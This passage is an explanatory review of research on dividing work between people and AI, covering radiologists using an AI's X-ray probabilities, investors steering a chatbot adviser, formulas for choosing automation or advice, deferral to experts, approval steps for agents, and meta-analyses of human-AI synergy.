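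The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It did not use the clinical history, so the radiologists could have information that it lacked. The main analysis covered two broad findings: opaque areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and nearby structures. For each finding, the radiologist estimated the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

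Most of the radiologists (159) read different patients in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The researchers could use these last two groups to see how the same person's answer on the same case changed.

Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the judgment of five experienced chest radiologists, who read every case. They counted a finding as present if the average of the five radiologists' probabilities was above 50%. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with a panel of specialists. Many chest conditions have no definitive test. The main results were similar when they set the standard in several other ways.

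The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given a random patient with a finding and a random patient without it, the AI gave the first a higher probability 85% of the time. Statistically combining the AI's output with the radiologists' own estimates would have raised this to 88%, so their estimates did add useful information. The clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

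On average, seeing the AI's probabilities did not bring the radiologists' estimates closer to the panel's. It did narrow the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, and the radiologists took about 4% longer. The probabilities made their estimates more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

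### The two errors

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how radiologists revise their estimates:

log-odds with AI = b × (weight of the AI's evidence) + d × (radiologist's own log-odds).

The log-odds of a probability p are log[p / (1 − p)]. The weight of evidence is the same measure Le and colleagues used in their house-price experiment. A radiologist who combined everything correctly would have b and d equal to 1, and would count only what the AI's output added to her own reading.

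The radiologists' first error was giving the AI too little weight. The estimated weights were 0.26 on the AI's evidence (b) and 0.88 on the radiologist's own assessment (d). Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding has a 20% chance of being present, and the AI's output is four times as likely if the finding is present as if it is absent. If that evidence is entirely new to her, she should move to 50%. With the estimated weights, she moves only to about 30%. Agarwal and colleagues call this "automation neglect", the opposite of automation bias.

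The radiologists' second error was treating the AI's output as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. A shadow that worries a radiologist may also have raised the AI's probability, in which case she counts it twice. This can move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a finding and the AI gives this patient a 30% chance. Taken alone, that is evidence for the finding. But if the radiologist already puts the chance at 60% because the image looks suspicious, 30% may be lower than the AI usually gives for such an image. If so, she should lower her estimate, but she raises it because she treats the AI's output as separate evidence.

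Only the second error, ignoring the overlap, can explain why the AI made some estimates worse. A radiologist who underweights good evidence still adjusts the estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. In 22.5% of the assessments, ignoring the overlap led the radiologist to adjust it in the wrong direction. In these cases, access to the AI increased the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1.

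### Assigning whole cases

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should read each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's probability. The choice depended on the AI's probability, a cost of $10 for each human reading, and the cost of a missed finding, which they varied. They assumed that a false alarm costs half as much as a miss, based on the radiologists' recommendations.

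For opaque areas in the lungs, the AI would decide almost every case if a miss cost less than $100. If a miss cost far more, radiologists would read 51% of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. The most accurate assignment would reduce errors and save about $4.90 of a radiologist's time per case, compared with sending every case to an unaided radiologist. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mainly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

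This supports removing people from some decisions, but not all. The radiologists did better than the AI when the AI was uncertain, so full automation was not the most accurate arrangement. The result also depends on the errors that radiologists currently make. If they combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to radiologists with AI assistance. Training might help, and 48% of the radiologists already did better on average with the AI than without it. But a newer model that could read the clinical history would remove part of the radiologists' advantage.

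Another objection to automation is loss of skill. Recht warns that practitioners who keep deferring to software lose expertise and that following rules all day makes them complacent, though he measures neither effect. Advocates of automation could answer that AI advice causes the same problems, since a doctor who consults an app about every patient also gets little practice at deciding unaided. If each case went entirely to either the AI or a radiologist, radiologists would at least still read some X-rays without help. But they would see few easy ones, and knowing that the AI had passed a case on could change how difficult they expected it to be. Agarwal and colleagues did not test this, and refer to a 2025 paper by Agarwal, Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*.

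### Investors who steer an AI adviser

In radiology, the AI produced its probability before the expert saw it, but someone who talks to a chatbot can also change what it recommends. Austin Moss, Jacqueline Wegner and Sarah Zechman studied this in May 2026 with data from an investment adviser built on ChatGPT models. According to Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY*, the data covered 3,141 conversations between February and June 2024, in which the AI recommended 4,535 portfolios. Customers invested in about 10% of those portfolios.

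The researchers judged the portfolios by their Sharpe ratio, which measures return in relation to risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns.

Each additional message an investor sent the AI was associated with a 2.1% lower Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, two quarters later. For a portfolio that earns 4 percentage points more than a risk-free investment, with a standard deviation of 10 points, that would lower the ratio from 0.40 to about 0.39. Mentioning a stock's ticker symbol was associated with a 9.5% reduction. These portfolios were riskier but did not earn less. Investors who wrote more ended up with fewer stocks and steered the AI towards ones that had recently risen.

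Choosing among the AI's recommendations did not help either, as the portfolios customers bought had lower Sharpe ratios than those they passed over. The odds of a purchase were 61.6% higher if the conversation ended while the market was open, and 43.2% higher when the AI's tone was positive rather than neutral, though neither timing nor tone indicates a portfolio's quality. For financially sophisticated investors, naming tickers was not associated with worse results, but sending extra messages and choosing among portfolios were, as they were for other investors.

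These associations do not prove that the investors' involvement caused the worse results, because the investors were not randomly assigned to write more or fewer messages. People who write a lot, or who already have a stock in mind, may have wanted more risk from the start. MIT Sloan describes research in which a language model recommended a larger share of stocks to men and to people with high financial literacy. Portfolios can therefore depend on who writes the prompts as well as how much they write.

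Moss, Wegner and Zechman also compared portfolios within the same conversation, and the last consistently did worse than the first, so fixed differences between investors can't explain the decline. But an investor may keep talking because the first portfolio was too cautious for them, and the Sharpe ratio does not measure whether they got the amount of risk they wanted. A stronger test would let a randomly chosen group of customers revise their portfolios and give the rest the AI's first recommendation.

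Even that first recommendation followed a customer's request, so it does not show what the AI would have chosen on its own. Chatbots can concentrate portfolios without much encouragement. ThinkAdvisor's *Chatbots Chase Headlines When Picking Stocks, Research Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all recommended a small number of assets, favouring large technology stocks, when researchers asked them to manage hypothetical household investments. In King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026), most models had nearly the opposite problem. They recommended safer portfolios than professional advisers did, with little reduction in long-term volatility. If the AI's own advice is poor, removing the investor from the process may not improve the results much.

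Having a person involved can also make people more willing to act on good advice. In a field experiment described by HEC Paris, a human banker worked with an AI without reducing the quality of its advice. Customers' decisions matched the advice more closely by 15.5 percentage points, which improved their returns. The researchers attributed this to emotional reassurance. The banker was a professional helping to deliver the advice, unlike the investors in the ChatGPT study, who were changing advice meant for themselves. According to Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?*, people are also more willing to rely on automated advice when they keep some control, though their interference may make it less effective. A hospital can avoid this trade-off by letting an AI read some X-rays alone, but an investment adviser cannot avoid it if clients must approve each purchase.

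## The case for dividing the work

The calculation that sent some X-rays to the AI and others to a radiologist reflects a third view, that an organisation can divide a single process by automating some cases, giving people AI advice on others and leaving the rest to people alone. Breast-screening trials have tested a version of this, in which an AI's score determines how many radiologists read a mammogram. Advocates still have to say which cases belong where, and that depends on how people's mistakes are related to the AI's.

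### When automation beats advice

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, distinguish two kinds of complementarity. Between-task complementarity exists when the AI is better at some cases and people are better at others. It favours automation, because an organisation can give the AI the cases it handles well and free people for the rest. Within-task complementarity, which favours using the AI as an adviser, exists when a person and an AI make different mistakes on the same case and the person can tell which advice to accept.

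*Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) traces such differences to information and capability. In its experiment on house prices, the AI worked from a table of data, while people could also see a photograph of the house. In its experiment on classifying images, people and the AI differed in how well they could interpret the images. A developer can remove the difference in information by giving the model the photograph, so a division of work based on that difference may not last.

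Fügener and colleagues express the choice between automation and advice as a formula. Let a be the AI's accuracy and h the accuracy of the unaided person. Let c be the chance that a person who would have been wrong accepts correct advice, and w the chance that a person who would have been right accepts wrong advice. (The paper writes c as r and w as r with a bar over it.) If the AI is right, the advised person is right either because she already knew the answer or because she accepts the advice. If the AI is wrong, she is right only if she knew the answer and keeps to it. Her accuracy is therefore

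a[h + c(1 − h)] + (1 − a)h(1 − w).

Automation has accuracy a. It does better than advice if

a(1 − h)(1 − c) > (1 − a)h(1 − w).

The left side is the share of cases in which the person needs the AI's correct advice and rejects it. The right side is the share in which she rescues the decision from the AI's mistake. Dividing both sides by (1 − a)h(1 − c) gives the condition in the paper:

[a/(1 − a)] / [h/(1 − h)] > (1 − w)/(1 − c).

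Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, the person is right 80% of the time, and she accepts the AI's advice 70% of the time when she is wrong and it is right. The left side is then 2.25. If she gives up a correct answer for wrong advice 40% of the time, the right side is 2 and her accuracy with advice is 89.4%, slightly below the AI's 90% alone. If she does so only 20% of the time, the right side rises to 2.67 and her accuracy to 91.0%, which is better than the AI alone.

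Advice also has to beat the person working alone, which it does if the same ratio is greater than w/c. Advice is therefore the best of the three arrangements when the AI's accuracy is between about 70% and 89% in the first example, and between about 53% and 91% in the second. If someone accepts good and bad advice equally often, advice is never the best arrangement. Her accuracy with advice is a weighted average of her own accuracy and the AI's, so whichever of them is more accurate would do better alone.

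The formula uses the same h whether the AI is right or wrong, so it assumes that the person's chance of being right on a given case does not depend on whether the AI is right. It also assumes that correct advice never makes someone abandon a correct answer, and that wrong advice never leads anyone to the right one.

It is doubtful that the person's and the AI's errors are independent when both examine the same image. Suppose the person in the second example is still right 80% of the time overall, but only 50% of the time when the AI is wrong. She now corrects fewer of the AI's mistakes, so her accuracy with advice falls from 0.910 to 0.895, and automation becomes the better choice.

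*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models people who, like the radiologists, treat the AI's evidence as entirely new even when it overlaps with their own. With more overlap, the AI has to be more capable before its advice helps at all, but it needs less capability to outperform the team by working alone, so advice is best over a narrower range. In this model, automation is always best once the AI is capable enough. The formula of Fügener and colleagues implies the same if c and w stay fixed, because a/(1 − a) grows without limit as a approaches 1. However, people might learn to accept more of a better AI's advice.

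### A test with photographs

Fügener and colleagues tested their approach with data from a 2019 experiment. Online workers classified 100 photographs, choosing among ten categories for each, such as different breeds of dog. One group of 146 worked alone, and another of 160 saw an image-recognition model's recommendations. The model classified 77 of the photographs correctly. It also gave a likelihood for each answer, so a system could sort the photographs by the model's certainty without knowing the right answers.

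The researchers then simulated different ways of assigning the photographs. The AI could decide alone, or one or more people could decide with or without its advice. In the main comparison there were as many human classifications available as photographs, so each photograph given to the AI freed a person to work on another. The most accurate division had three zones:

| Photographs, ordered by the AI's certainty | Number | Who decides |
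|---|---|---|
| Easiest for the AI | 64 | The AI alone |
| In between, where people and the AI perform similarly | 16 | One person with the AI's advice |
| Hardest for the AI | 20 | About four people per photograph, without advice |

Automating everything raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points over having one unaided person judge each photograph. Giving people advice on every photograph raised it by 11.7 points, and dividing the work raised it by 19.5. The AI alone was right 77% of the time, which implies accuracy of about 68% for an unaided person, 80% for a person with advice, and 88% when the work was divided.

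Most of the gain came from automation, with Fügener and colleagues attributing 16.9 points to substituting the AI for people and 3.0 to moving people to other photographs. Advice within the division reduced the gain by 0.4 points. This is good evidence for separating easy cases from hard ones, but it gives little support to the shared zone in the middle. Advice did add 6.1 points in a subgroup analysis with high within-task complementarity.

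The results also show why the hardest photographs went to people without advice. The researchers fitted lines relating accuracy to the AI's certainty and the number of people. For a photograph on which the AI is 30% certain, predicted accuracy is about 53% for one unaided person and 46% for one advised person. With ten people, it is about 80% without advice and 45% with it. Unaided people make different mistakes, which can cancel out when their answers are combined, but advised people seem to repeat the AI's mistake, so adding more of them does not help.

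Telling people how certain the AI was hardly changed the best division of the work, with 61 photographs automated, 21 shared and 18 left to people. A third group of 152 participants, who received this information, gave less weight to wrong advice but also slightly less to correct advice.

Dividing the work was not always the most accurate option: in the subgroup where the AI was superior, it raised accuracy by 25.6 points, while automating everything raised it by 25.9. The accuracy figures may also leave out the value of the time that automation frees. If people could use that time well elsewhere, an organisation might let the AI classify a photograph alone even though a person with AI advice would be slightly more accurate.

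Nobody in the experiment worked under the proposed division. Every participant saw all 100 photographs in random order, and people who saw only the hardest ones might tire or become more cautious. A newer model would also give high-confidence answers for more of the photographs, so the automated zone would probably grow. Other experiments suggest that dividing the work helps. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis, associates division of labour with greater synergy.

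### Learning when to pass a case on

The AI's certainty alone does not show whether a person would do better. A radiologist might also struggle with an X-ray that the AI is unsure about, or might know something that casts doubt on the AI's reading of an apparently easy one. Learning to defer is a method of training a model to account for how well the person is likely to do, as well as its own certainty.

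Developers begin with past cases for which they have both the correct answer and an expert's answer. They give the model two options for each case: answer it or pass it to the expert. During training, a wrong answer from the model costs one point. Passing a case on costs one point if the expert got it wrong, plus a fee k for the expert's time. The training procedure adjusts the model to reduce the total cost. If it works perfectly, the model passes a case on when

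P(expert is right | case) − k > P(model is right | case).

Suppose the fee for consulting the expert is 0.05. If the model has an 85% chance of being right and the expert a 95% chance, the model should pass the case on. If the model has a 60% chance and the expert 55%, the model should decide, even though it is unsure. A rule that sends people every case where the model is less than 80% certain would get both cases wrong.

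Another advantage of training the two parts together is that training can concentrate on the cases the model keeps, since its mistakes on the cases it passes on don't affect the final decisions. But this also fits the model to the people whose answers the developers collected. A hospital that hires less experienced radiologists may need to train the model again, because it would now handle some of the cases it passes on better than they would. The hospital also has to set the fee for passing on a case high enough that radiologists can keep up with the cases they receive.

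A system that learns to defer is human-in-the-loop as a whole, because the AI runs the process and decides when to involve a person. But the expert who receives a case may have full authority over it, and may use another AI as an adviser.

An organisation can also divide the work without training a new model. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) considers AI workflows that generate an answer, check it and revise it over several rounds. The organisation first runs the workflow on pilot tasks, and its experts grade the answers by the standards they apply to their own work. It uses these grades to choose a rule for releasing answers. The organisation then releases answers that satisfy the rule and sends the remaining tasks to experts. The paper calculates how many grades the organisation needs to reach a target rate of automation while meeting a quality requirement.

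Suppose experts check a random sample of the answers that the rule would release and find no mistakes. They need to check about 300 to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such answers are wrong, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. They need more if they find a mistake or if they choose the rule after looking at the same sample. For a task that comes up only a few hundred times a year, checking might take as much expert time as the automation saves.

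### When an AI agent should ask

An AI agent takes a series of actions, so it may have to decide many times in one job whether to involve a person. Developers often write approval steps into each application separately. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* proposes a shared component that handles requests for human input from all of an organisation's agents. The organisation specifies when an agent must ask, who should answer, what kind of answer that person can give and how the request reaches them.

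Suppose an agent that pays suppliers receives an invoice above its spending limit. It sends the component a request containing the state of the task, the payment it proposes, its confidence and any constraints. The component looks up the manager responsible and sends the request by a suitable channel, such as a messaging app if it is urgent. The manager might approve the payment, reject it or correct the amount. The component returns the manager's answer to the agent, which then continues. For a less risky action, the organisation might only want someone to monitor the agent.

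The shared component also keeps a record that the organisation can use to change the rules. According to the paper, repeated approval of similar actions may mean that the agent can safely take them alone, while frequent overrides may mean that it needs tighter limits. Approvals are weak evidence, though, if managers approve requests without examining them. Checking the outcomes of a sample of approved actions would be a better basis for giving the agent more autonomy.

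An agent that asks a person only when its confidence is low will not ask when it is confidently wrong. A rule based on the type of action, such as "ask before deleting a customer's records", avoids this problem because it does not depend on the agent's confidence. Developers of coding agents seem to use such rules. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examined a public collection of loops, which are specifications that let an agent keep working without step-by-step prompts. Human approval appeared in 36% of them, mainly before actions that were destructive, involved money, or affected live systems or outside parties. The paper recommends putting the human check on the irreversible step, partly because users trust plausible-looking plans too readily.

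The formula of Fügener and colleagues counts every mistake equally, so it leaves out consequences like these. *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) instead assigns the AI's role according to a task's risk and complexity. The AI works alone on simple, low-risk tasks and collaborates with people on complex ones. People supervise it on simple tasks where mistakes are serious, such as dispensing medication. On complex, high-risk tasks, people lead and the AI looks for weaknesses in their reasoning.

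Afroogh and colleagues see no justification for leaving people to work entirely without AI. That is hard to reconcile with the photograph experiment, where AI advice made people less accurate on the hardest images. It also conflicts with a study they cite, in which Dai and Singh found that avoiding AI was sometimes best for patients at intermediate risk, whose cases were the most uncertain. An AI that criticises a person's answer might do less harm than one that recommends its own answer, but the photograph experiment did not test that.

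### Why the division changes

Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, object that organisations cannot cleanly separate automation from augmentation, their term for people and machines working closely together on a task. They accept that an organisation chooses one or the other for a given task at a given time, but argue that each choice affects later choices and other tasks. They call this a paradox because the two approaches conflict yet depend on each other.

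One example is JP Morgan Chase's system for assessing job candidates. Experienced human resources managers spent a year working with an AI to find reliable predictors of performance and remove biased ones. The bank then used these criteria to automate the assessment. It could not have written the criteria at the start, because they depended on knowledge that the managers had never put into words. A company that automated immediately would have lacked that knowledge, but requiring permanent collaboration would have kept the managers doing work that the AI had already learned to do.

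Organisations can still divide the work. At each stage, it was clear who assessed JP Morgan Chase's candidates. But organisations should expect to revise the division, and should ask what people will learn from a task before taking it away from them. Raisch and Krakowski warn that emphasising either approach too much can start a self-reinforcing cycle that harms the organisation.

The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) agrees that an AI cannot automate a task and collaborate on it at the same time. It adds that a tool that tries and fails to automate a task also makes a poor collaborator, because it interferes with the expert's work. In the photograph experiment, the same model automated the easy images and advised people on those in the middle. Its advice on the middle images did not improve the result overall.

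Improvements in AI can also change the division of work abruptly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A firm can have the AI carry out several steps in a row and have a person check only the final output, which saves the time of checking each step.

Suppose a job has three steps that each take a person ten minutes. Checking the AI's work takes eight minutes, whether it covers one step or all three, and if the work fails the check, a person redoes all of it by hand. For a single step, the AI saves time only if it succeeds more than 80% of the time. For all three together, it saves time if 30q³ is greater than 8, where q is its chance of success on each step, so q must be above about 64%. An improvement from 40% to 60% would not change who does the work, but a further improvement to 70% would move all three steps to the AI at once, because that would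 save more time than moving only one or two. If the three steps have steps between them that only a person can do, each of the three needs its own check and the threshold returns to 80%.

The paper's data on occupations fit this account. The steps that AI carried out tended to be next to each other, and AI was more likely to carry out a given step in occupations where it also did the neighbouring ones. Jobs made less use of AI where the steps suited to it were scattered. A firm that sees no benefit from one improvement in AI may therefore still benefit from the next. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) points out that early improvements may have little effect and that a later one may lead the firm to redesign jobs suddenly.

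Using AI can also change people's skills. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *The Augmentation Trap Model* describes work by Caosun and Aral in which using AI raises output at first but can eventually leave people worse off than if they had never used it. Experienced workers may keep their expertise while less experienced ones delegate more and lose theirs. The formula of Fügener and colleagues doesn't account for this because it takes the person's accuracy as given. If the person in the example where advice was more accurate than automation became 70% accurate instead of 80%, her accuracy with advice would fall from 0.910 to 0.875, below the AI's 0.90. An organisation that repeated the calculation would then choose automation, even though its earlier choice to use AI advice had contributed to the loss of skill.

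### How people divide the work themselves

Workers consider more than accuracy when deciding what to hand over to AI. Research by He and colleagues from 2023, cited by Afroogh and colleagues, found that preferences for automation depended on the consequences of failure, the threat of AI replacing people, and how familiar and complex the task was. Participants were comfortable with full automation for some tasks because mistakes would be minor and easy to correct. In a 2019 study by Lubars and Tan, people were generally willing to let an AI take the initiative on unfamiliar tasks but wanted to keep control and make the decisions.

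These preferences fit the rules that coding agents follow better than they fit a rule based only on who is more accurate. Some preferences have nothing to do with performance. Afroogh and colleagues cite parents who want to read bedtime stories to their children themselves. Giving that task to an AI would defeat its purpose, however well the AI read.

People use chatbots both to delegate tasks and to collaborate on them. In early 2025, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* classified conversations with Anthropic's Claude and labelled 57% of them augmentation and 43% automation. It notes that the share of augmentation may be higher because people can edit the answers outside the chat. An automated task can also be a small part of a project that a person directs. But chat data leave out software that sends tasks to a model without anyone typing a message.

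*The AI Skills Shift* (2026) reports a much larger share of augmentation, 78.7%, in an analysis of 3,364 task-level patterns from Anthropic's data. It concludes that people overwhelmingly use AI to enhance their work. But 32.5 percentage points of that figure come from feedback loops, which the earlier paper counted as automation. In a feedback loop, a user may do little more than copy an error message back to the model so it can try again. If feedback loops count as automation, the share of augmentation falls to 46.2%, and automation becomes slightly more common.

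People also divide the same task differently. Fortune (2026) describes a field experiment in which 244 consultants used GPT-4 to solve a complex business problem. The researchers examined nearly 5,000 interactions and found three working styles, which led to very different outcomes. About 60% of the consultants were "cyborgs", who worked closely with the AI throughout, while others used it more selectively or handed over most of the work. They all had the same tool and kind of problem, so how people divide work in practice is not a reliable guide to which tasks suit automation.

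## Do people and AI together outperform the better of the two?

The three views predict different results for experiments in which people work with AI. A person with an AI should outperform the AI alone if people contribute something the model lacks, but the AI should do better alone if people mostly spoil its good answers. Advocates of dividing the work expect both results, depending on the task and who does which part.

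Two large meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis*, which the same three researchers released in October 2026, covers generative AI.

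### Why the baseline decides the answer

The experiments measure performance in many ways, including accuracy, quality and time taken. To put them on one scale, both meta-analyses use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (average of the combination − average of the baseline) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between participants. J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects a tendency to overestimate differences in small experiments. Researchers reverse the sign when lower scores are better, as with errors or time. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

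Suppose people average 70 points on a test, the AI alone scores 78, and people with the AI average 75, with a standard deviation of 10. Ignoring the small-sample correction J, g is 0.5 if the baseline is the person alone and −0.3 if it is the AI alone. People do better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI does alone. A hospital that must have a doctor decide needs the first value of g, and one that is free to let the AI decide needs both.

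Vaccaro and colleagues use the better partner as their main baseline because anyone free to choose could use that partner alone. They originally called a gain over the person alone "weak synergy". According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer objected that Google and Photoshop also make people better at their work, and that synergy ought to benefit both partners. The researchers then renamed it "human augmentation".

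Using the better partner alone as the baseline is stricter, but it puts the combination at a slight disadvantage. Researchers pick the better partner using the same noisy results that set the baseline, so when the partners perform similarly, they tend to pick whichever scored higher by chance. With 25 participants in each group and two equally good partners, this would lower the effect size (g) by roughly 0.1.

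### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that reported how well the person, the AI and the combination each performed. On average, the combination did better than the person alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than the better partner (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Even so, the combination beat both partners in 44% of the comparisons on decision tasks scored by accuracy.

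In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the experiments almost entirely tested AI-in-the-loop systems. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same experiments and found only two effect sizes from systems that acted unless a person vetoed them. The negative average is evidence against expecting synergy from AI advice, but we can infer little from it about how well people supervise a system that decides by itself.

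Results differed by type of task. In decision tasks, where participants chose among options or gave a number, combinations did worse on average than the better partner (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, where participants produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, combinations did better on average (g = 0.19). The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, but the gain for creation tasks was not (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48), and it was based on only 34 effect sizes. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), the press release, made a stronger claim, describing combinations as often better than either partner at many creative tasks.

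Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks mix work that needs human insight with routine work that AI does well, such as filling in the details of an image. In decision tasks, people and AI together did much worse than the better of the two alone when the answer was yes or no (−0.53) or a number (−0.81), but not when participants chose among several categories (0.11, not significantly different from zero).

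The results differed most by whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The AI was better in 249 of the 370 comparisons, about two thirds. Weighting the two results by those numbers gives −0.21, close to the overall average. If people had been better in just over half of the comparisons, the weighted average would have been about zero. The overall average therefore depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose, and it may fall as AI overtakes people at more of them.

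Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference, although researchers had put a great deal of work into both.

### Hotel reviews and bird photographs

To illustrate the contrast, Vaccaro and colleagues take two tasks from the same set of experiments:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
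| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Out of 100 hotel reviews, participants changed four more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Out of 100 birds, the AI got 27 wrong, and participants must have corrected at least 17 of those. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that synergy depends on each partner being able to correct the other's errors. They also describe a "dominance trap" in clinical data, in which people correct the AI less when it has a strong advantage.

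Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The original experiments support this only in part. For *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited about 25 online workers for each version of each task and asked each worker to classify 30 items. The "AI" answers, which the researchers had prepared, were right on 95% of 20 ordinary items, but on only 40% of one group of five harder items and 20% of another. Participants were told that the AI was 90% accurate overall.

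One group also saw warnings on the harder items, for example that the model was 20% accurate for that type. The combined figures of 69% and 90% appear to come from this group. With birds, only participants who saw the warnings did significantly better than unaided people, though the confidence interval for the improvement ran from 0 to 16 percentage points. On two similar kinds of woodpecker, people who saw the AI's answers without warnings did worse than people with no AI, so being good at recognising birds was not enough to stop them from following bad advice.

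With hotel reviews, the warnings did not improve accuracy on the reviews they covered. This is surprising because each review was either genuine or fake, so participants told that the model was usually wrong could have reversed its answer. They would have scored 87% without reading any reviews if they had done that on the ten harder ones and followed the AI on the rest, but they seem not to have used the warnings this way.

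In a third task, Cabrera and colleagues had people classify satellite images. People were right about 90% of the time without help, compared with 73% for the AI. Neither the AI's help nor the warnings significantly changed people's overall accuracy. A person who is better than the AI may therefore gain nothing from it, even when warned about its weaknesses.

### The October 2026 update on generative AI

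*AutoAnalysis* repeats the exercise for generative AI, with AI agents doing the searching, screening and data extraction. The agents screened 15,495 records and selected 420 papers containing 1,955 effect sizes. The studies are almost all different from those in the earlier meta-analysis, but the pattern is similar:

| Hedges' g of the combination | 2020–23 experiments | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
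| Compared with the person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Compared with the better partner | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes for the better-partner comparison | 370 | 171 |

The two estimates comparing human-AI teams with the better partner alone have overlapping confidence intervals, so they do not show that synergy has become harder to achieve. Without the eight outliers among its 54 experiments, the newer estimate shrinks to −0.20, which is still significantly below zero.

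The first row of the table draws on 451 experiments, of which only about one in eight tested the AI alone. The earlier meta-analysis required that test, but the update did not. Without it, most of the recent experiments can show that generative AI helped people, but not whether people with AI did better than the AI alone. The experiments that did include the test may differ from the rest, perhaps because researchers chose tasks that a model could complete by itself.

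*AutoAnalysis* reports that AI outperformed people by a wider margin on decision tasks, while the two performed about equally on creation tasks. Its text does not report whether creation tasks still show more synergy than decision tasks. Equal performance leaves more room for synergy if people and AI make different mistakes, but it is not evidence that synergy occurred. The evidence for an advantage on creation tasks is still the 34 effect sizes from before mid-2023, few of which could have involved current chatbots.

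In the newer experiments, division of labour was associated with a larger gain over the person alone (p = 0.005) and with greater synergy (p = 0.031). Explanations were also associated with a larger gain over the person alone, unlike in the earlier meta-analysis.

### How far the averages apply

Results varied so much between experiments that a company can predict very little about its own system from the average alone. For synergy, an estimated 98% of the variation in the earlier meta-analysis, and 94% in the update, reflected real differences between studies rather than chance (the I² statistic). In the earlier data, the true effects had an estimated standard deviation of about 1.1 around their average of −0.23. If they follow a bell curve, about 42% of them are above zero.

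Comparisons between kinds of task or system are weaker evidence than the averages. Both meta-analyses tested each characteristic separately, although the characteristics overlap. For example, AI has a larger lead in decision tasks than in creation tasks, so a difference between the two could be due to the kind of task or to the size of the lead. *AutoAnalysis* calls its comparisons exploratory and does not correct for the number of them. In the earlier study, the researchers had not preregistered the comparison based on whether people or AI did better alone.

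All the experiments in the earlier meta-analysis took place in a laboratory or online. According to Berger and colleagues, participants typically judged about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and without learning the correct answers. A radiologist who works with the same software for a year has more chance to learn where it goes wrong, at least if she finds out what happened to her patients.

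Berger and colleagues compared experiments that gave participants the correct answers with those that did not. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback. When person and AI together were compared with the better of the two alone, the effect size (g) was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, though neither differed clearly from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with g at 0.30 with feedback (−0.18 to 0.48) and −0.31 without it (−0.48 to −0.11). Explanations may help mainly when people can check whether their own answers were right.

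None of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between studies could explain the result. The figure of 0.30 also rests on only 24 effect sizes. In three experiments with detailed data, participants learned to follow a better AI more closely when they had informative signals about it. That would reduce the loss from involving them, but to outperform the AI they also have to learn when to disagree with it. Wissen.de's *Max-Planck-Institut* (2026) reports that it is still unclear whether the findings apply to generative AI. Stefan Herzog, one of the researchers, thinks chatbots could make personalised feedback easier to give.

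Better calibrating people's trust in AI may produce only modest gains. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) describes a test with questions on physics, mathematics and moral dilemmas. Adjusting how much people trusted the AI raised joint performance by 2.6 percentage points, and the gain was larger with a more capable model. Participants tended to underuse the AI where it could have helped.

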